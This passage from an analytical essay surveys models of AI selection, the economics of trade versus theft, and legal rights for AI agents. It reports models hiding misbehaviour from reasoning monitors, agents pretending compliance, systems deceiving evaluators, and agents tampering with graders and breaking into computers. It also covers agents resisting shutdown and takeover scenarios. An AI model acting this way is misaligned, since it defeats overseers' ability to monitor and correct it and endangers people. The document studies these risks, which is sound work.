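| m | Number of instances that a self-directed instance leaves after a normal generation |
| s | Targeting accuracy: the probability that people help an aligned instance. They help a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. |
| R | Number of instances that human help adds after a failure |
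| A | Number of instances that an instance leaves after a failure without human help |

Growth compounds from one generation to the next, so a simple average is misleading. A lineage that triples in nine generations and loses everything in the tenth has an average growth factor of 2.7, but it ends with nothing. The lineage that eventually outnumbers the rest is the one with the highest expected logarithm of growth. If people help only after failures, this is

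growth rate = p × log[A + (1 − s)R + (2s − 1)Rf] + (1 − p) × log[m(1 − cf)].

The first bracket is the average number of instances that each instance leaves after a shared failure, and it rises with f as long as s is above 1/2. The second is the number after a normal generation, and it falls with f. The two effects balance at

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + A/R)/(2s − 1),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The term p/c is the value of the insurance, which is high when failures are common and helping is cheap. Two things reduce it. People sometimes restore self-directed instances by mistake, which is the 1 − s, and a lineage that can restore itself has less need of people, which is the A/R.

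Selection therefore favours some alignment only if targeting accuracy is high enough:

s > [p + (1 − p)c(1 + A/R)]/[2p + (1 − p)c].

The same condition can also be written as a limit on AI autonomy:

A/R < (2s − 1)p/[(1 − p)c] − (1 − s).

Suppose that a shared failure strikes in 2% of generations and that helping costs 10% of an instance's resources. The formula then gives these aligned shares:

| Targeting accuracy | No self-repair | Self-repair at 10% of human capacity | Self-repair at 20% of human capacity |
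|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even under ideal conditions, four in five instances are self-directed. Selection favours no alignment when accuracy is below about 86%, or when autonomy is above about 20%, whatever the accuracy.

Giving well-behaved instances extra money, data or hardware in normal times works much better than rescue after a disaster. If this reward is worth a fraction B of an instance's usual yield and people target it with accuracy s, an aligned instance receives (2s − 1)B more on average than a self-directed one. Selection favours full alignment once that difference makes up for c, the fraction of yield an instance loses by being fully aligned. If that loss is 10%, a 10% reward is enough with perfect targeting, and a 12.5% reward is enough at 90% accuracy.

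The insurance result also assumes that instances of a lineage act independently, so that some are aligned when a failure comes. Copies of one model may all behave alike, and Lo and Zhao show that selection then produces either complete alignment or none. By their formula, the minimum targeting accuracy in the example above rises from 86% to about 99.4%, and the autonomy limit under perfect targeting falls from 20% of human capacity to about 0.6%.

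In Lo and Zhao's model, a failure eliminates every instance that is not restored, but they have no record from which to estimate how often such failures happen. Their model also leaves out the companies that own the agents. Today, a company will restore a failed AI model if that model makes money. Alignment then helps an agent get restored only if customers, courts or regulators have already made helpful AI models more profitable.

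### How the reward can weaken

A lineage can insure itself against failure by helping people or by repairing itself, and selection favours whichever yields more recovery per unit of resources. In Lo and Zhao's model, a unit spent on people yields (2s − 1)R/c units of recovery after a failure. If a unit spent on self-repair yields more than that, the aligned share drops straight to zero. The lineage still spends resources on protection, but none of them go to helping people.

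Growth can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose that a repair staff can fully restore 1,000 instances after a failure. If there are 100,000 instances, each gets a hundredth as much help, while its own ability to recover stays the same. A/R has risen a hundredfold. Whether alignment disappears for good depends on whether AI can keep growing without any human help, which requires

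p × log A + (1 − p) × log m > 0.

If this holds, the AI population grows without limit and the aligned share eventually reaches zero and stays there. If the sum is negative, failures keep shrinking the population, and alignment can return when there are few enough instances for human help to matter again. Some kinds of help, such as a software patch that can repair every copy at once, don't run short as the population grows.

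People may also stop rewarding agents that behave well. Checking how agents behave before supporting them takes effort, but everyone benefits from the better behaviour that follows. Lo and Zhao divide people into those who check and those who support agents at random. If both groups benefit equally, the checkers always do slightly worse and eventually die out, and alignment disappears too. If checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can spread, but only once enough people already do it. With fewer checkers, agents have no reason to improve, so checking has no benefit.

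As a description of society, the model is least convincing in treating checking as an inherited habit that spreads only if those who have it leave more descendants. People solve many such problems faster by paying for inspectors out of taxes. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change the result. But inspectors would need to judge AI systems without relying on other AI systems, and that ability may also decline.

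An appendix to their paper explains why. Keeping the skills to manage without AI slows growth in every generation and helps only when AI fails. If independence reduces normal growth by 30% and a serious failure happens in one human generation in ten, selection leaves about a third of people independent. If failures happen in one generation in a hundred, only about 3% stay independent. More reliable AI therefore leaves people less able to control it, without anyone deciding to give up control.

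### How much alignment people need

Selection settles on the aligned share that is best for AI growth, and this may be too low for people. Lo and Zhao assume that each unit of aligned activity raises human population growth, each unit of self-directed activity lowers it, and both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If the effects can increase without limit, people need an aligned share above

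harm/(benefit + harm).

If aligned activity does as much good as self-directed activity does harm, the required share of aligned activity is one half. In the example with 2% failures and a 10% cost, selection produces a share of at most 20%. If AI could grow faster than people without human help, the human population would shrink towards zero even while agents continued to provide some services to people.

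An AI population that cannot repair itself at all could not bring this about. As the number of people fell, they could restore fewer failed instances, so each failure would reduce the AI population more. The AIs would then do less harm, and the human population could recover. This is a version of Butler's hope in which people survive because the machines need them, even if the machines are not especially kind.

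Between these cases, luck can decide the outcome. In one simulation, a larger human population could restore more of each instance, which made alignment more worthwhile and helped the human population grow further. Frequent early failures were good for people. Lo and Zhao compare two runs that began identically. In one, five shared failures during the first human generation slowed the AI population, which gave the human population time to grow, and the aligned share passed the required level. The other run had only one early failure. AI grew quickly, alignment fell to zero and people headed for extinction. Alignment reached the required level within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs.

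Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 combinations of plausible-looking values, assuming that AI could not repair itself. The aligned share exceeded the share people needed in only 2.4% of them. Adding an everyday reward worth 20% of an instance's yield raised this to 36.4%. Without that reward, choosing favourable ranges for failures, costs, targeting accuracy and the required share raised it from 2.4% to 99.7%. These percentages depend on the ranges chosen and are not probabilities of survival.

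The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that self-directed activity harms people. This is reasonable when agents compete with people for land and energy, but an agent that ignores people might do them little harm while both are plentiful. The model also includes the size of the human population but not its influence, which even a large and growing population could lose.

### Punishment and pretence

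People can influence selection before a disaster happens, because for now they decide which systems get computing power. They could withhold it from agents that behave badly, but Lo and Zhao find that this works only if the penalty is neither too light nor too heavy.

The model has four kinds of agent. Self-directed agents risk the penalty. Compliant agents give up some growth to help people, pretenders to look helpful while behaving as before, and escapers to run on computers outside human control. In one example, helping reduces growth by 10%, pretending by 15% and escaping by 20%, and inspectors misjudge one agent in ten. The table gives each kind's growth as a share of what it would be without any of these reductions or penalties.

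| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Pretending | Escaping | Fastest-growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Pretending |

Agents still gain from bad behaviour if the penalty is light. A heavy penalty stops bad behaviour but also harms compliant agents that inspectors misjudge, while pretenders always avoid it. Honest compliance wins only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. This range widens if inspection is more accurate or if pretending takes more resources. If pretending takes fewer resources than complying, no penalty makes honest compliance win.

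Something similar has already happened in training. Lo and Zhao cite work by Baker and colleagues, who penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping. This involved one model changing during training rather than rival lineages competing, but the reward favoured concealment in the same way.

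Agents' good behaviour may also fade once people can no longer enforce it. Suppose that alignment lowers an agent's fitness by 5% per generation, people reward agents indiscriminately and AI goes through 50 generations in one human generation. A fully aligned lineage would then shrink to about 8% of its former size relative to a self-directed rival. If people keep favouring aligned agents, the decline can be much slower. In simulations of this, the average aligned share stayed at 87% or more during the first human generation after controls ended, even where selection would eventually reduce it to 20%. People could easily take those first decades as proof that the agents were safe.

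Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reaches a related conclusion about deception from a model in which AI systems design their own successors and people decide how much computing power each system's descendants receive. This amount of computing power is the system's fitness. A successor may have little in common with its parent, so fitness need not rise, and each system could design a successor less fit than itself.

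Harris therefore also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a copy that will only ever copy itself. These copies preserve each good design while other systems keep producing new ones. The population's average fitness then approaches the highest value that any line of descent can reach.

Suppose that fitness is the sum of two independent parts, real capability and success at deceiving human evaluators. If capability can earn up to 10 points and deception up to 3, an honest system with perfect capability scores 10 and loses to an equally capable system that deceives evaluators, which can score up to 13. Selection therefore pushes both capability and deception towards their limits.

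The result holds only if deception raises fitness. If evaluators usually detect deception and withdraw computing power, it lowers fitness and, by the same mathematics, selection favours honesty. The two parts may also be linked, since a system that spends effort fooling its evaluators has less left for the job. Laboratory experiments could test whether deception spreads among real language models.

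Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, because flattery does not work on an automatic test. A system could still exploit loopholes in the test. Objective tests also suit only goals that are easy to measure, a limit Christiano stressed in his 2019 story. A high average score does not guarantee safety either, because one rare design could cause a catastrophe even if almost every system scored close to the maximum.

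### Selection for usefulness

The comparison with wild nature may be wrong. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that living things compete and dominate because they have to keep themselves alive, which AI systems do not. An AI system produces answers for other people, and data centre staff keep it running. If the electricity fails, it stops and does not try to restore the power. Users choose the systems that serve them best, so selection favours docile systems, even slavishly flattering ones. Heylighen concludes that people need not worry about AI wanting to enslave or exterminate them. He worries more about chatbots agreeing with everything a disturbed user says, which has already contributed to psychosis and suicide.

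This objection fits the models, because Heylighen describes a market in which serving people earns more than it costs, which is Lo and Zhao's condition for full alignment, (2s − 1)B ≥ c. This also describes most AI products today fairly well, since a chatbot that ignored its customers would soon lose them. The disagreement is about how long the condition will hold and whom the agents serve.

An agent that is useful to its owner may be harmful to everyone else. Breeders of guard dogs select for obedience to the owner and hostility to strangers, and a firm choosing a negotiating agent may want similar traits. In Critch's production web, each company's software begins by serving that company very well. Most of the bad-incentives scenarios could happen even if agents obey whoever pays for them.

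Users also reward what seems useful to them, even when it isn't. Flattery, Heylighen's main worry, is a mild form of the deception in Harris's model, because it raises a system's ratings without making it more capable. It is therefore evidence that this kind of selection is already happening. Agents trying to please an automatic grader can do worse than flatter. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in breaking into another company's computers.

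Selection makes agents that are hard to replace more common, even if none of them has a drive to survive. Heylighen gives a good reason to doubt that agents will develop a lust for power merely because they can reason like people. But his argument that they will be docile depends on people remaining their customers. If agents increasingly work for other agents and can maintain their own hardware, human approval will have less effect on which of them multiply.

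### Whether costly values can survive

Even if competition rewards growth above all, agents that care about something else may not have to lose, because they can grow as ruthlessly as their rivals now and spend the proceeds on what they value later. Christiano called the general idea the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that whatever strategy a misaligned AI might use to gain lasting influence, people with comparable resources and their own AI systems could use a similar one. The name comes from game theory, where one can sometimes prove that the second player has no winning strategy by showing that the first player could copy it.

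In the earlier example, competition would lead the agents growing at 18% to postpone helping people, but not to give it up. They would instead grow at 20% like their rivals and keep their 99% share indefinitely.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that agents with good values can rely on this assumption. Some of the things people value, such as feeding a population, cannot wait 273 generations. A decent agent also cannot use some winning strategies, such as sincerely threatening to destroy a city. And values can change during a long delay. If a developer retrains an agent every year to make it grow faster, the agent may no longer care about its original purpose when the time comes to spend. The assumption also requires agents that developers can align, a weakness it shares with the proposal to give everyone a loyal representative.

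The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more hopeful and argues that competition can preserve values that people would recognise. One reason to think so is that human values themselves arose under competition. Individuals who deal with one another repeatedly do well by keeping promises and avoiding cheats, and agents that trade for years would face similar pressures. However, those pressures apply between parties who can help or hurt one another. European merchants who honoured their contracts with one another also bought and sold slaves. A society of agents could develop honesty, loyalty and even a kind of friendship without extending any of them to people.

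*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, assumes mostly favourable conditions. Superhuman AI is somewhat nice, experiments on weaker systems give useful warnings, strong defences stop any attempted intelligence explosion, and the new AI economy begins by setting the Earth aside as a protected zone. But nobody fully solves alignment, and no single authority is in charge. The essay's guess is that most biological humans would still die or die out within about 10 to 80 years, though it calls 80 very unrealistic. Some people might survive as computer copies or change themselves beyond recognition to keep up.

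The argument, which draws on Hanson, is that digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and at least a few lineages will be "grabby", trying to take as many resources as they can. Their descendants will be grabby too, and the grabbiest will own the most. This does limited harm while the solar system still has unclaimed matter. Once that runs out, whatever people keep is something an agent could use instead. For most of history, growing populations absorbed any surplus, and people lived close to subsistence. Hanson calls the present the "dream time" because wealth has grown faster than population and societies can afford to be generous, and he does not expect this to last.

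The essay uses the computer game Factorio, in which a stranded player builds an industrial economy on a planet with native creatures, to illustrate how generosity weakens. The author tried hard not to harm the creatures, and gave up an oil field in the middle of a colony even though this lost a lot of time. Then creatures from a small camp began attacking a nearby iron mine. Destroying the camp would have been easy, and the author readily thought of excuses for doing it. The author held back, but each expansion had made kindness harder. The essay compares this to the growth of real empires, whose members had ordinary human values.

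The essay's weakest step is its claim that a single grabby lineage is enough. A lineage that starts with a 1% share and a small advantage needs hundreds of generations to reach half, and the others can notice it growing before then. Fast software does not remove this delay, because agents can rewrite their code in minutes but still need chips, power stations and land to multiply. A lineage with a large advantage would leave the others much less time. The essay's timetable therefore depends on how quickly agents can build physical industry, but the essay does not estimate this.

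The essay proposes that the agents and people who still care about such things agree early on a permanent safeguard. Even a year's delay could matter a great deal, because fast digital minds might go through hundreds or thousands of years' worth of thought and change in that time, and the agents in control might then no longer want the safeguard. It would need the power to stop any grabby lineage and the judgment to leave harmless novelty alone, which would make it close to a singleton. Hanson objects that so much power could also prevent valuable change. The essay accepts that this danger is real but identifies no other way to avoid a bad outcome.

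A reader replied that nobody has described a believable route to a good outcome with such a power either. Someone watching the first industrial steam engines in 1712 might have foreseen ships and trains, but could not have planned for everything that followed, and trying to might have made matters worse. This is a good argument against designing a permanent authority now, but a weaker one against modest early rules about which agents get computing power, since people can revise those rules as they learn.

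## Whether stronger agents would trade with people or take from them

Even if selection favours agents that don't care about people, those agents might still leave people's homes, savings and farms alone. A supermarket chain doesn't need to care about its customers to sell them food instead of robbing them, because selling is more profitable. Some economists and legal scholars expect the same self-interest to restrain misaligned agents. Their argument depends on trade being more profitable than theft even when one side is much stronger than the other.

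### Law before values

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson argues that a law acceptable to both people and robots matters more than keeping robots weak or having shared values. When he asked his law and economics students what kind of robots they would like in future, most wanted weak, stupid and short-lived ones. About two dozen experts at a workshop that week were mostly willing to accept very capable robots, but thought it very important that the robots have the right values.

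Hanson compares the choice to having to emigrate. Emigrants would want a country where they could earn a living, buy things cheaply and not fear theft. Few would look for one full of sickly people, or choose by studying surveys of citizens' values. Once agents are vastly more capable than people, the choice is more like picking a country to retire to. Retirees have little to sell, so they mainly need neighbours who respect their property. Hanson thinks people could live comfortably on this "retirement income" if agents keep the peace among themselves with the same law that they apply to people. Sharing the law matters because agents would damage their own business by wrecking a legal system they all rely on, whereas a separate law for people could lapse without harming any agent.

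Rules also have the practical advantage that outsiders can check more easily whether they are followed, according to *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson. For example, outsiders can find out with some effort whether a company gives its staff proper toilet breaks, but they have almost no way of telling whether its policy on breaks is the best one by some agreed set of values. The reply accepts that values matter most if the first powerful AI takes control almost at once. Rules matter more if AI improves in steps and no single agent outgrows the rest of society, as in this scenario. But people can only enforce rules if they can see what agents are doing, and they eventually lose that ability in Christiano's 2021 story.

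Agents that grow rich by trade would also have reasons to defend property rights. An agent that earns more in a day than a village owns would gain little by robbing the village, and the robbery would alarm everyone else with something to lose, including other agents. Rich societies could easily confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, but they don't, partly because younger people would wonder whether they were next. Agents might have similar worries, because newer models will make them obsolete.

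This protects people only while agents see an attack on human property as a threat to their own. They might instead distinguish clearly between human owners and agent owners. Planters in the American South felt secure in their property under a legal system that let enslaved people own nothing. People over 80 also have protections that humans might lack in a world of agents: they vote, their children care about them, and most workers expect to be old one day. Even if the law keeps protecting human property, it would not stop people from losing power relative to agents. A reader of Hanson's post added that the law would have to prevent anyone from centralising power, since for most of history elites have used their power to rig markets and courts.

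### A game of trade and theft

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) examines how much self-interest would protect people from an agent far more capable than they are. The agent in his model gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people decide whether to punish it, for example by fining it or cutting its electricity and computing power.

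An agent does best if it steals and goes unpunished, because it gets what it wants for nothing. Trading is second best, and stealing and being punished is worst. The agent therefore trades if it expects people to punish theft. People will do so only if they lose less by punishing the theft than by allowing it. Suppose that an agent running a city's power grid steals $6 million. If replacing the agent would cost the city $4 million, the threat to replace it is believable. If the city depends on the agent so heavily that replacing it would cost $9 million, the agent knows that the city will tolerate the theft.

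In the model, people either always punish theft or never do. Real courts catch some thieves and miss others. Suppose that trade is worth 5 to the agent, unpunished theft 8 and punished theft −3. If q is the probability of punishment, stealing is worth on average

8(1 − q) − 3q = 8 − 11q.

Trade is better than theft when 5 > 8 − 11q, where q is the chance that courts catch a theft. This holds when q > 3/11, or about 27%, so courts can miss most thefts and trade will still be the better choice.

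This changes as agents gain influence over the courts. They could do so without bribing anyone, since judges might use agents to summarise evidence and legislators might use them to draft the rules on what counts as theft. Suppose courts punish 60% of thefts when agents have no influence, and none in cases that agents can influence.

| Share of cases agents influence | Probability of punishment | Average value of stealing | Better choice |
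|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 1.40 | Trade |
| 25% | 45% | 3.05 | Trade |
| 50% | 30% | 4.70 | Trade |
| 75% | 15% | 6.35 | Steal |

The agents switch from trading to taking once they can influence about 55% of court cases. Below that threshold they commit no crimes, so crime figures would not show that the courts were losing control over them. An agent that could gain influence over only a few more cases, without reaching the threshold, would have no reason to pay for it, because trading would still be better. But a group of agents that could pass the threshold together would gain up to 3 on every later deal. Agents might also pass it without trying, because courts found them useful.

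A larger gain from theft has the same effect as weaker courts. If unpunished theft were worth 20 instead of 8, trade would be the better choice only if the probability of punishment were above 15/23, or about 65%. The original courts, which punish 60% of thefts, would no longer deter even an agent with no influence over them.

### When people cannot punish an agent

Thompson then supposes that the agent is too strong for any government to punish. In a single encounter, it would steal. But several equally strong agents might each control a territory, and people could move from one to another. An agent that takes everything drives people away and has less to take next year, so it may prefer to skim, which means taking little enough that people stay.

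The choice depends on patience. Let S be what the agent gets by seizing everything this year, s what it gets in each later year after people have left, and T what it can skim every year. The discount factor δ is the value the agent puts on a tonne of zinc next year as a fraction of a tonne now. The agent skims if

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

Suppose an agent can either seize 10 tonnes this year and 2 tonnes each year after, or skim 4 tonnes every year. Seizing brings an extra 6 tonnes now but loses 2 tonnes in every later year. The agent skims if it values a tonne next year at 75% or more of a tonne this year.

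People are worse off if they cannot leave, perhaps because one agent dominates or the agents collude. The same formula still applies, but now the reason is that people who lose everything have no incentive to mine more zinc, so the agent's income falls even if they stay. The idea comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting hold on a country has an "encompassing interest" in its prosperity and will tax it instead of plundering it. Thompson expects an agent to be very patient because its owner can back it up and it has no natural lifespan. He also warns that training agents to care only about the short term, which some researchers hope will make them less likely to seek power, could make powerful agents more destructive.

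In the hardest case, the agent has only one opportunity to take anything, so it gains nothing by leaving people productive. But it can't steal zinc that people haven't yet mined. If people produce only enough for themselves, the agent has to choose between ignoring them and paying in advance for future zinc. It pays in advance if the delayed purchase is worth more than its next-best use of time and resources. For example, if the zinc is worth 5 to the agent on delivery and ignoring people is worth 4, the agent pays as long as the delay reduces the zinc's value to it by no more than 20%. This case draws on a study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

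Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once:

1. People cannot credibly punish the agent.
2. They have nowhere else to go.
3. The agent is impatient.

This makes catastrophe less likely than one would conclude from the agent's greater strength and different goals alone. But people could still be very badly off even if the worst outcome is avoided. Thompson notes that the patient monopolist might enslave people, and would then provide food, healthcare and education only as far as these raised output.

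The three protections can also fail together. Agents strong enough to ignore governments may be able to agree not to compete for people, which would remove the first two. Competition gives people somewhere to go, but it can also make their current ruler more dangerous by making it impatient. In the zinc example, an agent that values next year's tonne at 95% of this year's would normally skim. If there is a 30% chance each year that a rival will drive it out, the value falls to 0.95 × 0.7, or about 67%. That is below the 75% needed to make skimming worthwhile, so the agent seizes everything while it can.

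All the versions without courts also assume that people produce something the agent cannot get more cheaply without them. Suppose robots could run the seized mines and produce 6 tonnes a year. Seizing the mines would then bring 10 tonnes this year and 6 in every later year, compared with 4 a year from skimming, so the agent would seize them however patient it was. Refusing to work would not help people either, because the agent wants the land and ore, which already exist. Thompson defends the assumption by arguing that an agent has better things to do than mine zinc and will find it cheaper to leave the mining to people. That may not remain true when firms can make more agents, which is also the main objection to the legal proposals.

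He also considers an agent that needs nothing from people but harms them through pollution or other side effects. People could pay it to stop, and the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But people who own nothing the agent wants couldn't pay it.

### Historical cases

Relations between Native Americans and white settlers are a hard test of this optimism, because the settlers became much stronger than the Native Americans. Anderson and McChesney's *Raid or Trade?* (1994) treats the transfer of land as a choice between bargaining and fighting. At first, settlers mostly acquired land by treaty, because fighting was dangerous and they had to do much of it themselves in local militias. Once the United States had a larger standing army, taxpayers elsewhere paid for the fighting, and battles became more frequent.

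This fits Thompson's claim that strong parties respond to incentives, but it also shows how quickly peaceful trade can end when raiding becomes cheaper. Agents' owners might likewise be more willing to take from people if someone else paid for the resulting conflict.

The Cherokee had more legal protection than most Native American nations. By the late 1820s they had a written constitution, a newspaper and productive farms. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia defied the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson, who wanted the Cherokee removed, did not enforce it. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee, acting without their government's authority, signed a treaty giving up the land. Soldiers began forcing the rest out in 1838, and about 4,000 of some 16,000 people died as a result.

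Medieval England is a closer parallel to the patient monopolist. The crown protected Jewish moneylenders and helped them collect debts because it could tax their profits. In the thirteenth century Henry III ruined many of them with heavy taxes, and in 1275 Edward I banned them from lending at interest. In 1290 he expelled all the Jews from England, and Parliament granted him a large tax the same year. Religious hostility played a large part, but the crown's financial interest in protecting them had also shrunk along with their wealth, and by 1290 the king could gain more by expelling them.

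These cases disprove any general claim that trade or legal rights are enough to protect a weaker group. We can't use them to estimate how often protection fails, because they were chosen as examples of failure, and many strong parties have kept their agreements with weak ones. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. People design AI agents and start out in control of the courts, advantages that Native Americans did not have over settlers. Settlers also needed Cherokee land to grow food, whereas agents will compete with people for land only if they need it for things such as data centres and power stations. But some settlers opposed removal on moral grounds, and misaligned agents might have no such objections.

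### Rights to own and trade

The legal scholars Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people could make trade more attractive to AI agents by giving them legal rights. They start from current law, under which an agent is its developer's property. An agent that shares 40% of its developer's goals is worth less than a replacement that shares 80%, so the developer has a strong incentive to shut it down or retrain it. A sufficiently capable agent would expect this and resist, which would give people even more reason to shut it down. Threatening to punish the agent would do little to deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

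They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They illustrate it with these payoffs to people and to AI:

| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People hold back | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

A peace treaty would not solve the problem, because the two sides "cannot credibly commit to not capture or destroy the institutions that enforce contracts". Whoever broke the treaty might leave no court where the other side could sue. Giving agents a right not to be switched off wouldn't be enough either, because people could not convincingly promise to respect it as AI became more capable, and it would help agents only at people's expense.

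Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI agents the rights companies already have to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. An agent could then trade a new vaccine for computing time to use for its own goals. Each deal would be small enough for an ordinary court to enforce, and both sides would gain from it. In their example, a completed deal is worth 3 to each side and a successful attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker, so an agent would gain more from 1,667 deals than from an attack. An agent that makes 1,000 deals a year would reach that number in less than two years, and an attack would end the deals. Rights would also give agents something to lose, so fines could deter them. Salib and Goldstein leave out the right to vote, which they think is probably unnecessary.

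Peace is still not guaranteed in this game. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by continuing to trade, so mutual fear could start a fight. Peace also requires the gains from trade to last long enough, which again depends on what people have to sell.

### Agents that firms can copy

In a forum discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader named Seth Herd asked whether agents with property rights would soon own everything. The two authors replied that people could keep trading even with agents that do every job better, because trade depends on comparative advantage, meaning who gives up least by doing a job. They imagine an agent that wants to find prime numbers and has limited computing power. It could use a chip to control a robot that looks after its servers, but it would then find fewer primes. It may therefore prefer to have people look after the servers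 in exchange for something it can easily provide, perhaps a vaccine.

Herd objected that this treats agents as a roughly fixed workforce, when firms can copy them as long as they have the hardware. Suppose an hour of an agent's time is worth $100 because chips are scarce. It then makes sense to pay a person $20 an hour to maintain the servers. But if manufacturers can keep adding chips until an extra hour of work by an equally good robot costs $1, nobody will pay a person much more than that for the same job. Comparative advantage would still make some trade possible, but people might not earn enough from it to live on.

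One author accepted that there were no guarantees and thought much would depend on which resource was scarce. People might be doomed if covering the Earth in solar panels was the cheapest way to get more electricity, but they might be fine if fusion reactors in space were almost as cheap. People could also trade with one another, and even a small share of a vast economy could make them very rich by today's standards. The author compared people to South Koreans, who became much richer by trading with the United States even though Americans remained richer.

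Copying also limits how much agents can earn. If anyone can run another copy of a good agent, competition drives the price of its work down towards the cost of running it. Most of the gains then go to customers and to the owners of chips, land and power stations, who at first are people. Agents would grow rich mainly where something stops others from copying them, or where they gradually acquire these scarce resources.

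Herd suggested giving property rights to the first advanced agents but not to every copy they make, and capping how much they can own. He also warned that agents might respect property only until they are strong enough to ignore it, a problem that trade alone cannot solve. In that case, the wealth they had gained through years of peaceful trade would help fund their takeover.

### Companies run by agents

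Giving agents rights or duties requires knowing which agent did what, which is difficult when the agents are software. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a householder who accepts an AI agent's offer to speed up the home internet. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and brings in models from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of the agents has used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the rest admits responsibility. A court could not easily determine how many agents were involved or which one to punish.

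Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp". Like any company, it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. People would own it and AI agents would run it. Each A-corp would have a secret digital key, which its owners would give to a managing agent. The manager could give other agents limited permissions, such as letting one spend up to $100 and another only read network settings. A bank or shop would check a permission against a public registry before accepting an order. The law would treat anything done with a valid permission as an act of the A-corp. The registry would also identify the A-corp's human owners, who would normally risk only the money they had put in.

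Since agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, managers would have good reason to keep A-corp assets away from agents they didn't trust. An A-corp that chose its agents badly would lose its money and close. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with fairly stable goals, and to respond to fines and lawsuits as companies do. They think the law should eventually require AI agents to act through A-corps in any significant dealings with the public. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued instead for banning businesses run by algorithms, on the grounds that they would be useful mainly for crime.

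An agent might use an A-corp to gather resources while behaving well, then turn on people once it was strong enough. Arbel and colleagues reply that agents would seek resources anyway, and that A-corps would at least make this visible and let courts confiscate the assets. An agent with a reliable legal income would gain less by going rogue, and other A-corps that profited from the legal order would help to defend it. These are good reasons to expect less trouble while courts are strong, but an agent planning to turn on people would wait until courts were weak. The other A-corps might not help either, because even a thousand separately registered companies could be run by copies of one model with much the same goals.

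Another objection is that successful A-corps would control much of the economy and speed up gradual disempowerment. Arbel and colleagues reply that the gains from automation must go to someone, and without A-corps they may well go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and distribute the money, perhaps as a basic income. Voters could keep agents out of critical sectors, or limit an A-corp's size until it had a good record. Lawmakers could also require developers to train their models in different ways, so that agents don't all have similar goals.

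This reply is convincing about income but less so about power. It relies on voters and legislators staying in charge, and one of the main worries is that they won't. Human owners are another safeguard, since they could take the profits and close an A-corp that pursued its own aims. But the board in Critch's scenario had the same power over its AI chief executive and stopped using that power because supervision slowed the company down.

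A more limited approach would avoid giving agents property. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose that people should be able to authorise an agent to use their existing online accounts, for example to compare products or book a flight. The agent could do only what the user was allowed to do, and the user could withdraw permission at any time. Platforms could not reject an agent just because it was a machine if it met certified standards of safety and accountability. The agent would accumulate nothing in its own name, but this also means that fines could not deter it, so the law would have to act on its user or developer. An agent that handled millions of people's purchases would also have power over what they buy, even if it owned nothing.

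### Ownership as a restraint and a route to power

Courts can punish an agent more heavily if it owns property they can take away. In the trade-or-steal game, an agent lost 3 if it was punished for stealing, and trade was the better choice when the probability of punishment was above 27%. If the agent owns enough that a court can impose a loss of 30 instead, the threshold falls to 3/38, or about 8%. An agent with a lot to lose may therefore trade rather than steal even when courts punish only one theft in ten.

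But an agent can also use its property to hire lawyers, fund election campaigns, and buy the newspapers and data centres that officials depend on. If a rich agent can reduce the probability of punishment from 60% to 5%, stealing becomes profitable again despite the heavier penalty. Wealth restrains an agent only if it raises the possible loss faster than it lowers the chance of punishment. Salib and Goldstein leave out voting rights, but this changes little because companies influence legislation without being able to vote.

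Laws could keep agents restrained and make it harder for them to gain power by barring agents and A-corps from political spending, capping their size, and stopping them from running the courts and regulators that supervise them. Such laws would be easiest to pass while agents own little, because once agents own a great deal, they or their owners will have the means and motive to oppose the laws.

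## Experiments with AI agents competing in markets

In Thompson's model of trade and theft, agents deal fairly only while they expect to be punished for cheating. Researchers have begun to test how language models behave when they compete for money, mostly in small artificial markets where lying goes unpunished.

### Bidding agents that revise their own strategies

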